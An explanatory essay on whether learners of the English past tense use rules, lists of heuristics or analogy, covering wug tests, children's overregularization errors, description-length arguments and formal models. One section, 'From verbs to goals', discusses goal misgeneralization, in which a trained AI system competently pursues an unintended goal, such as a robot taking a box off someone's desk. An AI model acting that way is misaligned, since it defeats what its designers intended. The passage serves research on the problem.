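# Learned rules or lists of heuristics: how to tell them apart, and what each implies for how learned goals generalize

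## Rules, lists of heuristics and analogy: the terms of the question

Regular English verbs form their past tense by adding -ed, which is pronounced differently depending on the last sound of the stem, as in "stopped", "played" and "melted". Among irregular verbs, "go" becomes "went", "sing" becomes "sang" and "hit" stays "hit". Since the 1980s, psychologists, linguists and builders of neural networks have used the past tense to study a general problem: a learner that gives the right answers may have learned one compact rule, a long list of narrow habits, or only a store of examples with which it compares each new case. These learners give similar answers on familiar material but can differ on unfamiliar material, so the problem also bears on AI systems, which regularly meet situations that their training did not contain.

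Irregular verbs are few but common. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann, 2022) trains and tests neural networks on 4,253 English verbs, of which 218, about one in twenty, are irregular. That is a count of types, meaning different words. Irregular verbs are much more prominent in a count of tokens, meaning how often the words occur. The psychologist Steven Pinker's lecture *Words and Rules* (2001) lists the ten most frequent verbs in a million-word sample of English, from "be" and "have" to "see" and "get", and all ten are irregular.

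Many irregular verbs also come in families, such as "sing, sang" and "ring, rang", or "string, strung" and "fling, flung". The verbs in a family resemble one another, but no single property is common to them all, so it is hard to state a rule for membership. Pinker points out that a rule changing the vowel to "u" in verbs that begin with two consonants and end in -ng would wrongly include "bring" and "spring", and would miss "stick" and "spin", whose past tenses are "stuck" and "spun".

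### Berko's invented words

A child who says "witches" may have memorized the word. *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (Berko, 1958) used invented words to test whether children know anything beyond the words they have heard. An experimenter showed each child a picture of a birdlike animal and called it a wug, then showed two of them and asked the child to finish the sentence "There are two ...". To test the past tense, the experimenter described a man who knows how to rick and did the same thing yesterday, and the child had to say what he did yesterday. The children were between four and seven years old, and twelve adults supplied the answers that counted as correct. Linguists call such an invented word a nonce word, and the procedure is now known as the wug test.

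Nobody had ever told these children the plural of "wug", yet 91% said "wugs". Similarly, 78% gave "binged" as the past tense of "bing", and 73% gave "ricked" for "rick". If the children had only stored words, they would have had nothing to retrieve and should have declined to answer, so they must have applied something they had learned from old words to new ones.

The children did not always extend the regular endings to new words. While 91% could give the plural "glasses", only 36% gave "tasses" for the invented word "tass". The past tense showed a similar gap, with 73% correct on "melted" and 33% on the invented "motted". Adults often formed the past tense by changing the vowel instead of adding the regular ending, which children hardly ever did. Half of the adults made "bing" into "bang" or "bung", and three quarters made "gling" into "glang" or "glung", while only one of the 86 children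 said "bang". A pattern is called productive if speakers extend it freely to new words, so the vowel change was productive for the adults but not for the children.

The number of verbs that follow a pattern does not alone explain whether the pattern becomes productive. Berko counted about nineteen English verbs that stay unchanged in the past, like "cut", and only about ten that end in -ing and change their vowel. Yet the adults gave the past tense of the invented verb "mot" as "motted", not "mot". Berko's explanation was that nearly every common verb in -ing changes its vowel, whereas verbs in -t are inconsistent ("hit, hit" but "pit, pitted"). If that is right, adults hold at least one narrow pattern alongside the general one, and a complete account of what they know must include both.

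### Three ways to answer a new word

A rule is a short general statement that applies to every item of a kind, whatever the item resembles. A learner that stores the rule "add -ed to a verb" needs to know only that a new word is a verb. A list of heuristics is a set of many narrow pairs of cue and response, such as "after -ip, add a 't' sound" and "after -ay, add a 'd' sound". Each pair is valid for only some cases, and no single statement underlies them all. The learner looks for a cue that fits the new word and gives the response stored with it. A learner that uses analogy over exemplars stores the words themselves with their past tenses, without a rule or cues, and treats a new word like the stored words most similar to it.

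For the invented verb "plip", the rule, the cue for -ip and analogy with the neighbours "clip", "flip" and "slip" all give the past tense "plipped". An experimenter who hears "plipped" therefore cannot tell which of the three produced it.

Other verbs are more informative. For "spling", the rule gives "splinged", while a cue for -ing, or the neighbours "cling" and "fling", may give "splung". "Ploamf", one of the odder items in *Words and Rules*, sounds like no English verb. The rule still applies, but a list with no cue for -mf gives no answer, and analogy has only distant neighbours to draw on. A list or a memory can handle such verbs with a default, the response a learner gives when no stored exception or more specific pattern applies. Defaults could also explain overregularization, a mistake in which children give an irregular verb the regular ending. A child who fails to retrieve "went"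 would fall back on "goed".

Real proposals combine these mechanisms. Pinker's words-and-rules theory, for instance, uses a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory for irregular ones. The difference between a rule and a list is also partly a matter of degree. In *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, Albright and Hayes (2003) built a learner with many rules, each with a confidence score based on how well it works for known verbs. One of those rules may cover only verbs that end in a particular kind of sound, which makes it close to a heuristic. Predicting how a learner will generalize requires knowing how wide a range of cases each rule or heuristic covers, and what happens to a case that none of the narrow ones fits.

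### Why rule-like behaviour is no proof of a rule

Berko took the children's orderly answers as evidence that they operate with rules. The nonce words do rule out recall, but the inference to rules is less secure. A child who correctly ends "wugs" with a "z" sound and "biks" with an "s" sound need not know how to choose between the two, because English does not let a word end in "g" plus "s" or in "k" plus "z". The child needs only to add some hissing sound, and the general sound pattern of the language determines which. Berko saw this and included words such as "cra", "tor" and "lun", where English would permit either sound. Between 79% and 86% of the children got these right.

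The failures on "tass" are ambiguous too. Most children said "one tass, two tass" with great conviction. Berko describes a rule with a gap, in which children add "s" or "z" unless the noun ends in a hissing sound. In *The Wug Test*, the linguist Danny Hieber instead explains the same replies by a template, under which a noun that ends in a hissing sound already counts as plural. Both accounts yield "two tass", and Hieber notes that two speakers can produce identical forms from different underlying grammars.

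Rules and lists of heuristics are generally hard to tell apart by their answers. A learner could store a separate cue for every sound that can end an English verb, each paired with the correct regular ending. Its answers would match the rule's on every regular verb that sounds English. Only a verb ending in a foreign sound, such as the one at the end of "Bach", would show that the learner was using a list. A learner doesn't need explicit cues, either. The first neural network for the past tense, which David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented in the mid-1980s, produced regular and irregular forms through one set of weighted connections, with no separate rule.

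Settling the dispute therefore takes finer evidence than whether a child can say "wugs". In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson list three points on which theories with a separate rule system and theories with a network of connections lead to opposite predictions: whether children acquire the regular ending suddenly, whether it applies uniformly whatever a word's sound or meaning, and whether damage can disrupt the rule system alone.

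### What a rule saves, and whether learners find it

One reason to expect rules is that they are short. The saving can be worked out exactly. Suppose there are 1,000 verbs and eight possible patterns, that 900 verbs follow the regular pattern, and that the other 100 are spread over the remaining seven. Alice and Bob both have the list of verbs, and Alice wants to tell Bob the pattern of each. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, use this kind of set-up to define a two-part code, in which the sender first transmits a hypothesis and then whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The total cost in bits is

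L = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h)

where h is the hypothesis, α(h) is the probability that the code assigns to it in advance, X stands for the inputs (the verbs) and Y for the labels (their patterns). A hypothesis earns its place if it shortens the second term by more than it adds to the first.

Without a rule, Alice names one of eight patterns for each of the 1,000 verbs, which takes three bits per verb, or 3,000 bits. With the rule "add -ed unless the verb is an exception", she has to say which 100 verbs are exceptions, which takes about 464 bits, and then name one of the seven other patterns for each exception, which takes another 281. The total is about 745 bits, plus the length of the rule. The rule therefore saves bits if Alice can state it in fewer than about 2,255 bits, or some 280 characters of ordinary text. With the real proportions, 218 irregulars among 4,253 verbs, and the same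 eight patterns, she needs 12,759 bits without the rule and roughly 1,850 with it, again plus the length of the rule.

So regularity in the data makes a short description possible. If the eight patterns had been equally common and scattered at random, no rule would have helped much. But a rule plus a bare list of exceptions is not the only short description. If verbs ending in -ing mostly share a pattern, a few narrow cues will cut the 281 bits further, and the shortest description of English may well be a default with some heuristics on top. Alice could also state no rule and use a very short symbol for the common pattern, which would bring the total to about 750 bits. The number of bits measures how much structure a description captures, but doesn't reveal much about the form in which a learner holds that structure.

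A learner also may not find a short description even when one exists. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. After ordinary training, a network scored 100% on the training strings and 56.4% on the longer ones, where guessing gets about 50%. A network whose weights the researchers set by hand scored 100% on both and took about 870 bits to describe. They then trained a network from random weights with an objective that explicitly rewarded short descriptions and so favoured the hand-set solution. This network also scored 100% on the training strings, but it scored 60.4% on the longer ones and took about 2.8 million bits to describe.

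In some cases training even leads away from a compact solution that a network already has. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started small recurrent networks at exact solutions to simple artificial languages and continued optimizing them. One network handled matched parentheses and took 113 bits to describe. An evolutionary search with a standard penalty on large weights turned it into a network of 1,140 bits whose error on test strings was 10.7% above the theoretical optimum. When the search penalized description length instead, the network stayed at 113 bits. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also moved networks away from the exact solutions. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, showed for one such language that the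 correct solution is not an optimum of the common training objectives, so bad luck in the search is not the whole explanation. These results come from toy tasks and mostly tiny networks, and they leave open whether networks sometimes learn rules, but they show that perfect training scores and the availability of a short rule are not enough to infer that a network has learned one.

### From verbs to goals

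The same uncertainty arises about what a trained system is trying to do, although the step from verbs to goals is an analogy and needs its own evidence. A learned goal is what a trained system actually pursues, which may differ from what its designers trained it to pursue. A situation is out of distribution if it is unlike the cases in training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system whose behaviour seemed right in training competently pursues an unintended goal in such a situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the system no longer does anything sensible. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that it can happen because two versions of a model can both do well on the training data and still behave differently later. Which version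 emerges depends on the biases of the architecture and on chance, including the seed, the random starting point of a training run. Their definition requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as achieving a goal, not that the system represents one internally, so it leaves open whether a rule or a list of habits produces the behaviour.

Suppose a robot earns reward for keeping the corridors of an office building passable. During training, every loose object it meets is a box, a cable or a trolley in a corridor, and it carries each one to the storeroom. This behavior fits the intended goal, but it fits three separate habits (box to storeroom, cable to storeroom, trolley to storeroom) and the goal of gathering loose objects in the storeroom equally well. If a ceiling tile falls in the corridor of a new building, a robot with either goal removes it, while a robot with the three habits drives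 past. If a box is on somebody's desk, the robot with the intended goal leaves it alone and the other two take it. A learned goal can therefore be compact but wrong, and a list of habits can fail because it doesn't cover a new case. A more direct test, for systems that accept instructions, is to hold the situation fixed and change the goal. *EVOKE* (2026) describes 812 pairs of cases that share a situation but differ in goal, built from games the agent had not seen. The initial policy chose correctly under both goals in 19.5% of the pairs, and in more than half of its errors it took the action that suited the other goal. That is good evidence of habit, but when training has fixed the goal, as with the robot, an experimenter can change only the situation.

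## What children's errors show

Many English-speaking children say "went" correctly for months, then begin to say "goed" as well, and some years later say only "went" again. Psychologists call this U-shaped learning, because the share of correct forms drops and then recovers as the child gets older. The drop cannot come from imitation, because parents do not say "goed". The recovery is puzzling too, since parents seldom correct such errors and children take little notice when they do. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990) reproduces a conversation in which a child says that a teacher "holded" the baby rabbits, and keeps saying "holded" although an adult twice uses "held" in reply.

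On the traditional explanation, a child first memorizes each past tense separately, so "went" is no harder than "played". Once the child has memorized enough regular verbs, they notice the pattern and form the rule "add -ed". The rule can be applied to any verb, including "go", so the first "goed" marks when the child has learned it. Rumelhart and McClelland's network had no separate rule, yet it went through a stage of making such errors when the researchers trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. If adding many regular verbs is enough to produce "goed", the error does not prove that a child has learned a rule.

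### Counting the errors

To choose between these explanations, researchers needed to know how often children make the errors and when, but few had counted the correct forms along with the mistakes. Marcus and colleagues searched transcripts of the everyday speech of 69 children and found 11,514 past-tense forms of irregular verbs. The published version, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), reports 83 children and 11,521 forms.

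They defined the error rate as the number of overregularized forms divided by the total number of overregularized and correct irregular forms. Both "eated" and "ated" count as errors. They excluded bare stems, as in "Yesterday I come", because a child who says this is probably not marking tense yet.

Whether bare stems such as "come" count as errors affects the shape of the curve. Suppose a young child refers to the past a hundred times and says "come" 40 times, "came" 57 times and "comed" three times. A year later the same child says "came" 90 times and "comed" ten times. By Marcus and colleagues' measure, which leaves out bare stems, the error rate has risen from 5% to 10%. If bare stems count as errors, the rate has fallen from 43% to 10%, and there is no U. Their measure shows which past form a child chooses, but not how well the child handles the past tense as a whole.

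The errors were rare. Among the 25 children with individual transcripts, the median rate was 2.5% and the mean 4.2%. The exception was a boy called Abe, whose father, the psychologist Stan Kuczaj, recorded him between the ages of two and a half and five. Abe's rate was 23%, and he produced 511 of the 804 errors in the collection. When all the children's forms are pooled, the rate is 7.0% with Abe and 3.1% without him.

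The other well-documented children also never went through a stage in which errors were the norm. In each child's worst month, the error rate was 6% for Adam, 12% for Sarah, 21% for Eve and about 50% for Abe. The errors also lasted for years. Adam and Sarah still made them at five, and first-graders in a separate collection of speech made them at a rate of 2.8%.

The counts did support one part of the U, an early period without errors, in two children. Adam's recordings contain 424 correct irregular forms before the first error. If his overall error rate of 1.8% had applied from the start, the probability of a run that long would have been less than one in a thousand. The same holds for Sarah, with 253 correct forms. The early recordings of Eve and two other children are too short to show whether they had such a period. Adam later made errors on 15 verbs that he had previously used correctly,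 so new and harder verbs don't fully explain his decline.

### Blocking and failures of memory

Marcus and colleagues explain the low rate with a principle called blocking, in which retrieving an irregular form from memory stops the rule from applying. A child who fails to retrieve "came" applies the rule and says "comed". This explanation applies the words-and-rules theory of Pinker, one of the researchers, to children. It treats children and adults alike, except that children have heard each irregular form less often. In *Why do children say "breaked"?*, Marcus points out that many adults would say "strived" because "strove" is too rare to come readily to mind. On this account, children can outgrow their errors without correction from parents, because every "came" they hear strengthens their memory of it.

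The effect of word frequency fits this account. The more often Abe's parents used an irregular past tense, the less often he got it wrong, with a correlation of −0.45 across 66 verbs. The correlation was also negative for all 18 other children studied, averaging −0.33. But any learner that improves with exposure would show the same pattern, so it does little to distinguish a rule from other explanations.

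Rhyming verbs provide a sharper test. If children store irregular forms in a memory that links similar words, "flung" and "swung" should help them remember "stung". If they produce regular forms with a rule, regular verbs that rhyme with an irregular verb should not affect how often they get it wrong. If a single network produces both forms, both kinds of rhyme should have an effect. For ten children, Marcus and colleagues added up how often the adults used irregular verbs that rhymed with each irregular verb in both stem and past tense. The children made slightly fewer errors on verbs whose irregular rhymes the adults used more often. The average correlation was −0.08, and the direction was the same for nine of the ten children. For regular rhymes, the average was 0.04, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

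The words-and-rules theory predicts this pattern, but the correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation between verbs. Since the detected effect is so small, failure to detect the other one is weak evidence that it is absent.

Stronger evidence comes from "do", "have" and "be", which serve both as main verbs ("do a favor") and as auxiliaries ("did he go?"). Marcus and colleagues cite Stromswold's analysis of 40,000 sentences in which children used these verbs. The children overregularized the main verbs about as often as other irregular verbs, but never the auxiliaries. The irregular forms are identical in the two uses, so a learner that relied on sound alone could not have treated them differently. The children's use of -ed evidently depended on grammatical category, as a rule for verbs would. However, a list of heuristics could do the same if its cues included a word's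 role in the sentence.

The researchers also tested whether an influx of regular verbs triggers the errors. Regular verbs made up about a quarter of all verb tokens in the speech that Adam, Eve and Sarah heard, both before and after the first error. The children's own regular-verb vocabularies grew faster before the errors began than during them. Adam's grew by about twelve verbs a month before and seven during. Because a running total tends to grow more slowly as it gets larger, the researchers made a second estimate based on how many verbs recurred in successive recordings, a method biologists use to count animals. This estimate gave slightly more support to the influx idea for Adam, but none for the other two.

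The first errors did coincide with reliable marking of the past tense. Adam began to supply irregular past forms in at least 90% of the places that required them at about two years and eleven months, the age of his first recorded error. This fits the blocking account. Children who cannot retrieve "came" can fall back on "come" until they learn that English requires a past form, and after that they have only "comed" left.

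### Low averages and long runs of errors

If blocking is correct, errors are lapses and should be rare once a child knows the irregular form. Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, defends a different account, in which the child for a time accepts both "came" and "comed". The two forms compete, and "came" gradually replaces "comed" because it is the only one the child hears. Maratsos shows that this competition need not produce a high overall error rate. A child who got a common verb wrong a quarter of the time for two weeks, and never again, would have an average error rate of 0.3% for that verb over a three-year record.

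Recordings would probably miss those two weeks. Researchers recorded Adam for about 45 minutes a week, which Maratsos estimates captured one-fiftieth of what he said. A verb that occurs six times in the transcripts may therefore have occurred about 300 times in his speech.

Pooling verbs adds to the problem, because a few very common ones dominate any total. In Marcus and colleagues' table for Abe, "say" occurs 280 times in the past tense, with three errors. Forty other verbs each occur fewer than ten times and together contribute only 152 forms, of which 89 (59%) are errors. "Say" therefore has more weight in the overall rate than all forty combined. Similarly, Adam's error rate was 3.6% overall on Maratsos's count, but 54% for verbs recorded fewer than ten times, which made up 22 of his 53 irregular verbs. Marcus and colleagues had excluded such verbs from several analyses because a rate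 based on two or three uses is unreliable. Maratsos replies that the average over a group of verbs is more reliable than the rate for any one of them.

A high error rate on rare verbs is compatible with blocking, because a child who has never learned "flew" has nothing to block "flied" with. Maratsos therefore looked at errors made after each child's first recorded use of the correct form, and found that they were still common. For Adam this check covers only eleven verbs, but Abe's record is much richer. Abe said "ate" in his first month of recordings but kept saying "eated" for many months afterwards. Seven more of his common verbs were similarly slow to improve, and "come", "hear" and "win" showed no clear improvement by the age of five. Only "fall" behaved as blocking predicts, with a run of errors that nearly stopped once "fell" appeared.

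Abe's errors also followed a pattern. He usually said "comed" but hardly ever said "finded", although his parents used "came" and "found" about equally often. Maratsos cites Stemberger's finding that Abe tended to prefer the form whose vowel he used more often, which favoured "comed" over "came" but "found" over "finded".

Poor memory is also an unlikely explanation for Abe's errors. He had a large vocabulary for his age, spoke fluently and marked the past tense more consistently than Adam or Sarah. Maratsos finds that Abe's regular past tense developed alongside the irregular one, so forms like "came" had to compete with a strong regular pattern from the beginning. Adam and Sarah had used irregular forms for months before regular ones became common. Marcus and colleagues suggest another reason for Abe's higher error rate. Children who still leave some verbs unmarked may do so just when retrieval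 fails, so their failures do not show up as errors, while Abe's nearly always did. This could explain some of the difference between the children, but not why Abe's retrieval kept failing on verbs he had used correctly many times.

Denser recordings support Maratsos. In *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) followed one boy, whom they call Brian, from age two to nearly four, and recorded 8% to 10% of his speech for most of that period. His overall error rate was 7.8%, but it reached 43.5% in one set of recordings just before his third birthday. Before Brian first said "goed" on tape, he had been recorded using "went" correctly 21 times, and his mother 1,040 times. He continued to make errors with "go" for about two months after that, and with "come" for nearly a year. Since the tapes hold only a fraction of what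 he heard, he must have heard "came" thousands of times.

Brian also said "droved", which accounted for ten of his eleven errors on "drive". Blocking does not easily explain this form, because a child who says "droved" has retrieved "drove", which should have stopped the rule. Marcus and colleagues answer that the child sometimes retrieves the word without the information that it is a past tense, and so treats it like a stem. That is possible, but it stretches the idea of retrieval failure to cover cases in which retrieval partly succeeds.

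Brian began to make errors on irregular verbs steadily at two years and ten months, about a month after he began using more distinct regular verbs than irregular ones. His errors on plurals, such as "mans", began three months before his verb errors, and regular nouns vastly outnumber irregular ones from the start. Maslen and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct regular words matters. It also matters, in a different way, in the Tolerance Principle, a formula for how many exceptions a rule can have and still be productive. However, a child who was learning that tense is obligatory would also use a growing number of regular past tenses, and one boy's record is not enough to tell which of the two caused his errors.

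### Losing "mouses" without a rule

If competition is the better description, something must still make the wrong form lose. Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013), in *Error and expectation in language learning*, offer a mechanism from animal research. Rats learn to fear a tone that precedes a shock, but they fear it less if the experimenter adds tones without shocks while keeping the number of tone-shock pairings the same. The rats learn when an expected shock doesn't come, and children might learn in the same way when they don't hear a word they expect.

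The researchers modelled plural nouns, with "mouses" and "mice" in place of "goed" and "went". Their learner associates cues in a scene with words. After each scene, the strength V of every cue that is present changes by

ΔV = β(λ − ΣV)

where β is the learning rate, ΣV is the summed strength with which the cues present predict the word, and λ is 1 if the learner hears the word and 0 if not. Take two cues, "several things" and "several mice", and a learning rate of 0.1. When the learner sees mice and hears "mice", both cues rise from 0 to 0.1 as predictors of that word. When it next sees several cups and hears "cups", the cue "several things" has wrongly predicted "mice" and drops to 0.09, while "several mice" was not present and stays at 0.1. Over many scenes, the general cue loses its hold on "mice" and the specific one keeps it.

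The errors arise from the same process. Most plurals that a child hears end in -s, so early in learning the child comes to expect that ending when seeing several things of any kind. This expectation competes with "mice" and can produce "mouses". As the child comes to rely on the specific cue, the competition weakens and the error disappears. The error does not come from a rule, and the child outgrows it without needing a blocking principle or correction.

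The model also led to the counterintuitive prediction that practice with regular plurals such as "rats" should increase errors like "mouses" early in learning and reduce them later. After Ramscar and colleagues tested children's memory for items with regular plural names, four-year-olds made more errors on irregular plurals, while six-year-olds made fewer. If children came to use "mice" reliably only through hearing or saying "mice", there would be no obvious reason for the six-year-olds' improvement.

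The result removes the argument that children must have rules because they could not recover from these errors by learning alone. It explains less about how children produce regular forms. The model measures how strongly "mice" competes with other words, and its designers built in the assumption that regular plurals share an -s that follows a common form. A child who says "wugs" has to attach that ending to a new word, and the competition between "mice" and "mouses" does not explain how the child does this.

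### The rarity of the opposite error

Children can also make the opposite error, giving a regular verb an irregular past tense. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Why Children's Grammar Mistakes Are Smarter Than You Think* (2026) describes such errors as rare and gives the example "My sister truck me", in which "trick" follows the pattern of "stick, stuck". Marcus and colleagues report finding very few misplaced irregular patterns, such as "brang" for "brought", and did not count them in their error rate. Similarly, children in Berko's experiment hardly ever changed the vowel of an invented verb.

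The imbalance suggests that -ed works as a default. If -ed and the change from "i" to "u" were habits of the same kind and strength, children would say "truck" for "tricked" about as often as they say "sticked" for "stuck", and they don't. A rule would explain this well, but so would a very broad habit, since far more verbs take -ed than any one vowel change. The adults in Berko's study, who knew the narrow patterns well, also extended them to new verbs, as they would if those patterns were weaker habits of the same kind.

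Children also have fewer chances to treat a regular verb as irregular, because about three quarters of the past-tense forms in everyday speech are irregular and many regular verbs resemble no irregular family. Some of these errors would be nearly impossible to spot. A child who treats "want" like "hit" will say "Yesterday I want it", and a transcriber cannot tell this from a failure to mark tense.

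### What recordings leave open

Larger samples can settle some of the dispute. Brian's recordings already make it hard to maintain that errors are brief lapses in every child, and equally dense records of more children would show whether Brian and Abe are typical. More data won't settle which average to report, because the averages measure different things. The error rate over all tokens measures how often a listener should expect an error. An average over verbs better indicates how well the child has mastered the irregular vocabulary, and the error rate in the months after the first correct use comes closest to testing blocking.

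Kuczaj got different error rates by asking children to complete sentences with the past tense of real irregular verbs. Three- and four-year-olds made errors 29% of the time, and five- and six-year-olds 49%. But in such tasks children hear the stem just before they answer, which seems to encourage errors. Marcus and colleagues compared Abe's correct and incorrect uses of the same verbs within the same recordings. An adult had said the stem earlier in the conversation in 10.4% of the cases with errors and 4.4% of the cases without.

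Other uncertainties would remain even with a complete record of everything a child said. Supporters of blocking could reply to Maratsos that children need hundreds of uses before they retrieve "came" reliably, but as Maratsos observes, their account would then predict the same errors as competition. Competition is also compatible with rules, because a stored word can compete with either a rule or a network's connections. And a correct regular form such as "played" may come from memory. Only tests with invented verbs can rule this out, and they also let the experimenter choose which real verbs each invented one resembles.

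## Formal models of rule learning, analogy and their mixture

An experiment with invented verbs can distinguish rules from analogy only if researchers have worked out beforehand which past tenses each hypothesis predicts. "Speakers use a rule" is too vague to give predictions, because it doesn't specify which rule they use, how they found it, or what happens when it competes with a pattern like "sing, sang". Linguists and psychologists have therefore turned the hypotheses into procedures. Most take a list of known verbs and return one or more past tenses for a new verb, often with a score for how good each should sound.

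### Building rules by merging words

The Minimal Generalization Learner is a computer program that starts with one rule per word and merges rules that make the same change. Albright and Hayes, in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, use "miss" and "press" as an example. From "missed" the program derives the rule "add a 't' sound after 'miss'", and from "pressed" it derives the equivalent rule for "press". It then compares the two words, moving left from the end, where the "t" is added. Both words end in an "s" sound, so it keeps the "s". The vowels differ, but both are short and made towards the front of the mouth, so it keeps the features they share. It replaces everything further left with a variable that stands for any sounds. The merged rule adds "t" to any verb that ends in a short front vowel plus "s", and it is the narrowest rule that covers both words.

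Further words widen the rule. For example, adding "laugh, laughed" extends it from "s" to voiceless fricatives, the consonants such as "f" and "s" that speakers make by forcing air through a narrow gap without using the voice. The same process applies to irregular verbs, so "fling, flung" and "cling, clung" yield a rule that changes the vowel before -ng.

The regular ending has three pronunciations, and merging alone would leave a separate set of rules for each, so Albright and Hayes gave the program a list of sound sequences that cannot end an English word. When the program adds a bare "d" to "need", the result ends in a listed sequence, and the program infers that speakers insert a vowel there. A similar inference covers "missed". The program then arrives at a single rule that adds "d" to any verb, but with the help of knowledge that the researchers supplied. They defend this by citing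 experiments in which infants seem to know which sound sequences their language allows long before they learn its endings.

Each rule gets a score. Its scope is the number of known verbs that fit its context, and its hits are the verbs in that scope for which it gives the correct past tense. The plain ratio of hits to scope would rate a rule that works for 5 verbs out of 5 above one that works for 990 out of 1,000, although the second has far more evidence behind it. The program therefore corrects for small samples:

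p* = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

confidence = p* − z √(p*(1 − p*) / scope)

The constant z sets how strict the correction is. With z = 0.67, the rule with 5 hits out of 5 gets a confidence of 0.83, and the rule with 990 out of 1,000 gets 0.99.

For a new verb, the program tries every change it has learned, such as adding "d" or turning "i" into "u". For each change, it applies the rule with the highest confidence. The output is a set of candidate past tenses, each scored by the confidence of the rule that produced it. This fits human judgements. Albright and Hayes note that because English has "wing, winged", "wring, wrung" and "sing, sang", speakers entertain several past tenses for "spling", some better than others.

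The researchers trained the program on 4,253 verbs. It learned the broad rules within a few dozen words and spent most of the remaining time refining narrow ones. When the researchers held out a tenth of the verbs at a time and had the program produce their past tenses, its first choice was almost always the regular form with the right pronunciation. It therefore got the held-out irregular verbs wrong, much as a speaker who had never heard "went" would get the past tense of "go" wrong.

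### Adding up similarities

The Generalized Context Model contains no rules. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed it to explain how people sort objects into categories, and linguists later adapted it to words. *Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy* (Rácz, Beckner and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to the English past tense, and the paper's *Supplementary Information* gives the calculation.

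The model first measures the distance d between the new verb and each stored verb, which is the smallest total cost of turning one into the other. Inserting or deleting a sound costs 1, and replacing one sound with another costs between 0 and 1, depending on how much they differ. It then converts distance into similarity:

η(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j) / s)

where i is the new verb, j is a stored verb and s controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The support for a pattern C is the share of all the similarity that comes from verbs following that pattern:

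S(i, C) = Σ η(i, j) over the verbs j in C / Σ η(i, k) over all stored verbs k

The smaller s is, the more the model copies the nearest neighbour instead of drawing on the whole vocabulary. Rácz and colleagues use 0.9, at which one verb at distance 1 counts as much as about nine verbs at distance 3. Albright and Hayes had used 0.4 in their own version, where one verb at distance 1 counts as much as 148 at distance 3.

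Under this formula, analogy can also handle a verb like "ploamph", which has only distant neighbours. The model divides by the total similarity, so only relative distances matter. If a strange sound puts every stored verb two steps further away, every similarity shrinks by the same factor and each verb's share of the total stays the same. Regular verbs will usually have the largest combined share because they are so numerous, so the model can treat -ed as a default without having a rule for it.

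### One rule and one memory

Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince developed the words-and-rules theory in a reply to Rumelhart and McClelland's network. Hayes (2000), in *A Phonologist's View of the Past Tense Controversy*, describes the reply as mostly critical. Pinker and Prince mainly argued that the network failed most obviously on forms like "ploamph", where a learner would need rules.

Their theory, also called the dual-route or dual-mechanism account, is the one Marcus and colleagues applied to children. In this theory, a past-tense form retrieved from memory blocks the rule. Memory links words that sound alike, so it can also produce a past tense for a verb it doesn't contain, such as "splung" for "spling". If memory produces no suitable form, the rule adds -ed.

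This explains why the irregular families keep attracting new members while -ed still works for words that resemble no known verb. It doesn't specify how similar a new verb must be to the stored ones before memory overrides the rule, so it can't produce scores on its own. It does predict that a verb's sound should affect how good an irregular past tense seems but not how good the regular one seems, except where a plausible irregular form competes with it. McClelland and Patterson dispute this prediction.

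### The verb "splive"

Rácz and colleagues work through the invented verb "splive", whose past tense could be "splived" or, on the model of "drive", "splove".

In the Minimal Generalization Learner, "splived" comes from a rule that adds "d" to verbs ending in fricatives such as "v", "s" and "f". The rule is right for 698 (98%) of the 712 verbs it covers. "Splove" comes from a much narrower rule for verbs in which the vowel of "drive" comes between one of a small set of consonants and "v". Of the eight known verbs that fit, this rule works for "drive", "strive" and "dive" (whose past tense can be "dove") and fails for "arrive", "thrive", "contrive", "connive" and the rare "rive". Its confidence is 0.37 after the correction. Dividing the regular rule's score by the sum of the two scores gives "splived" 0.73.

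The Generalized Context Model compares "splive" with 14 irregular verbs that change their vowel in this way, among them "drive" and "stride", and with 1,301 regular verbs. Of the regular verbs, 83, such as "hive" and "line", are similar in form to the irregular ones, and the rest are a mixed group. The model also favours "splived", with a score of 0.57. This score can't be compared with the 0.73, because the researchers rescale both models' scores to the range of people's responses, which changes the 0.73 to 0.36.

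In the words-and-rules theory, the rule produces "splived", and memory may produce "splove" because "splive" resembles "drive" and "strive". So all three accounts allow both forms.

The accounts make different predictions when the verb or the speaker's vocabulary changes. If the verb is "splibe" instead of "splive", the Minimal Generalization Learner can no longer use its rule for fricatives and may have to fall back on the general rule, which is right for about 95% of verbs, so "splibed" should sound slightly worse than "splived" did. On the words-and-rules theory, the rule applies just as before. Now suppose a speaker learns a new verb, "sprive", with the past tense "sprove". In the Generalized Context Model, this gives "splive" a very close irregular neighbour, so "splove" immediately becomes more acceptable. In the Minimal Generalization Learner, the narrow rule's hits rise from 3 out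 of 8 to 4 out of 9, which helps every verb in its scope equally, however much it resembles "sprive". On the words-and-rules theory, the new verb enters memory and the rule stays the same. Researchers have run experiments with both kinds of change.

### Forty-one invented verbs

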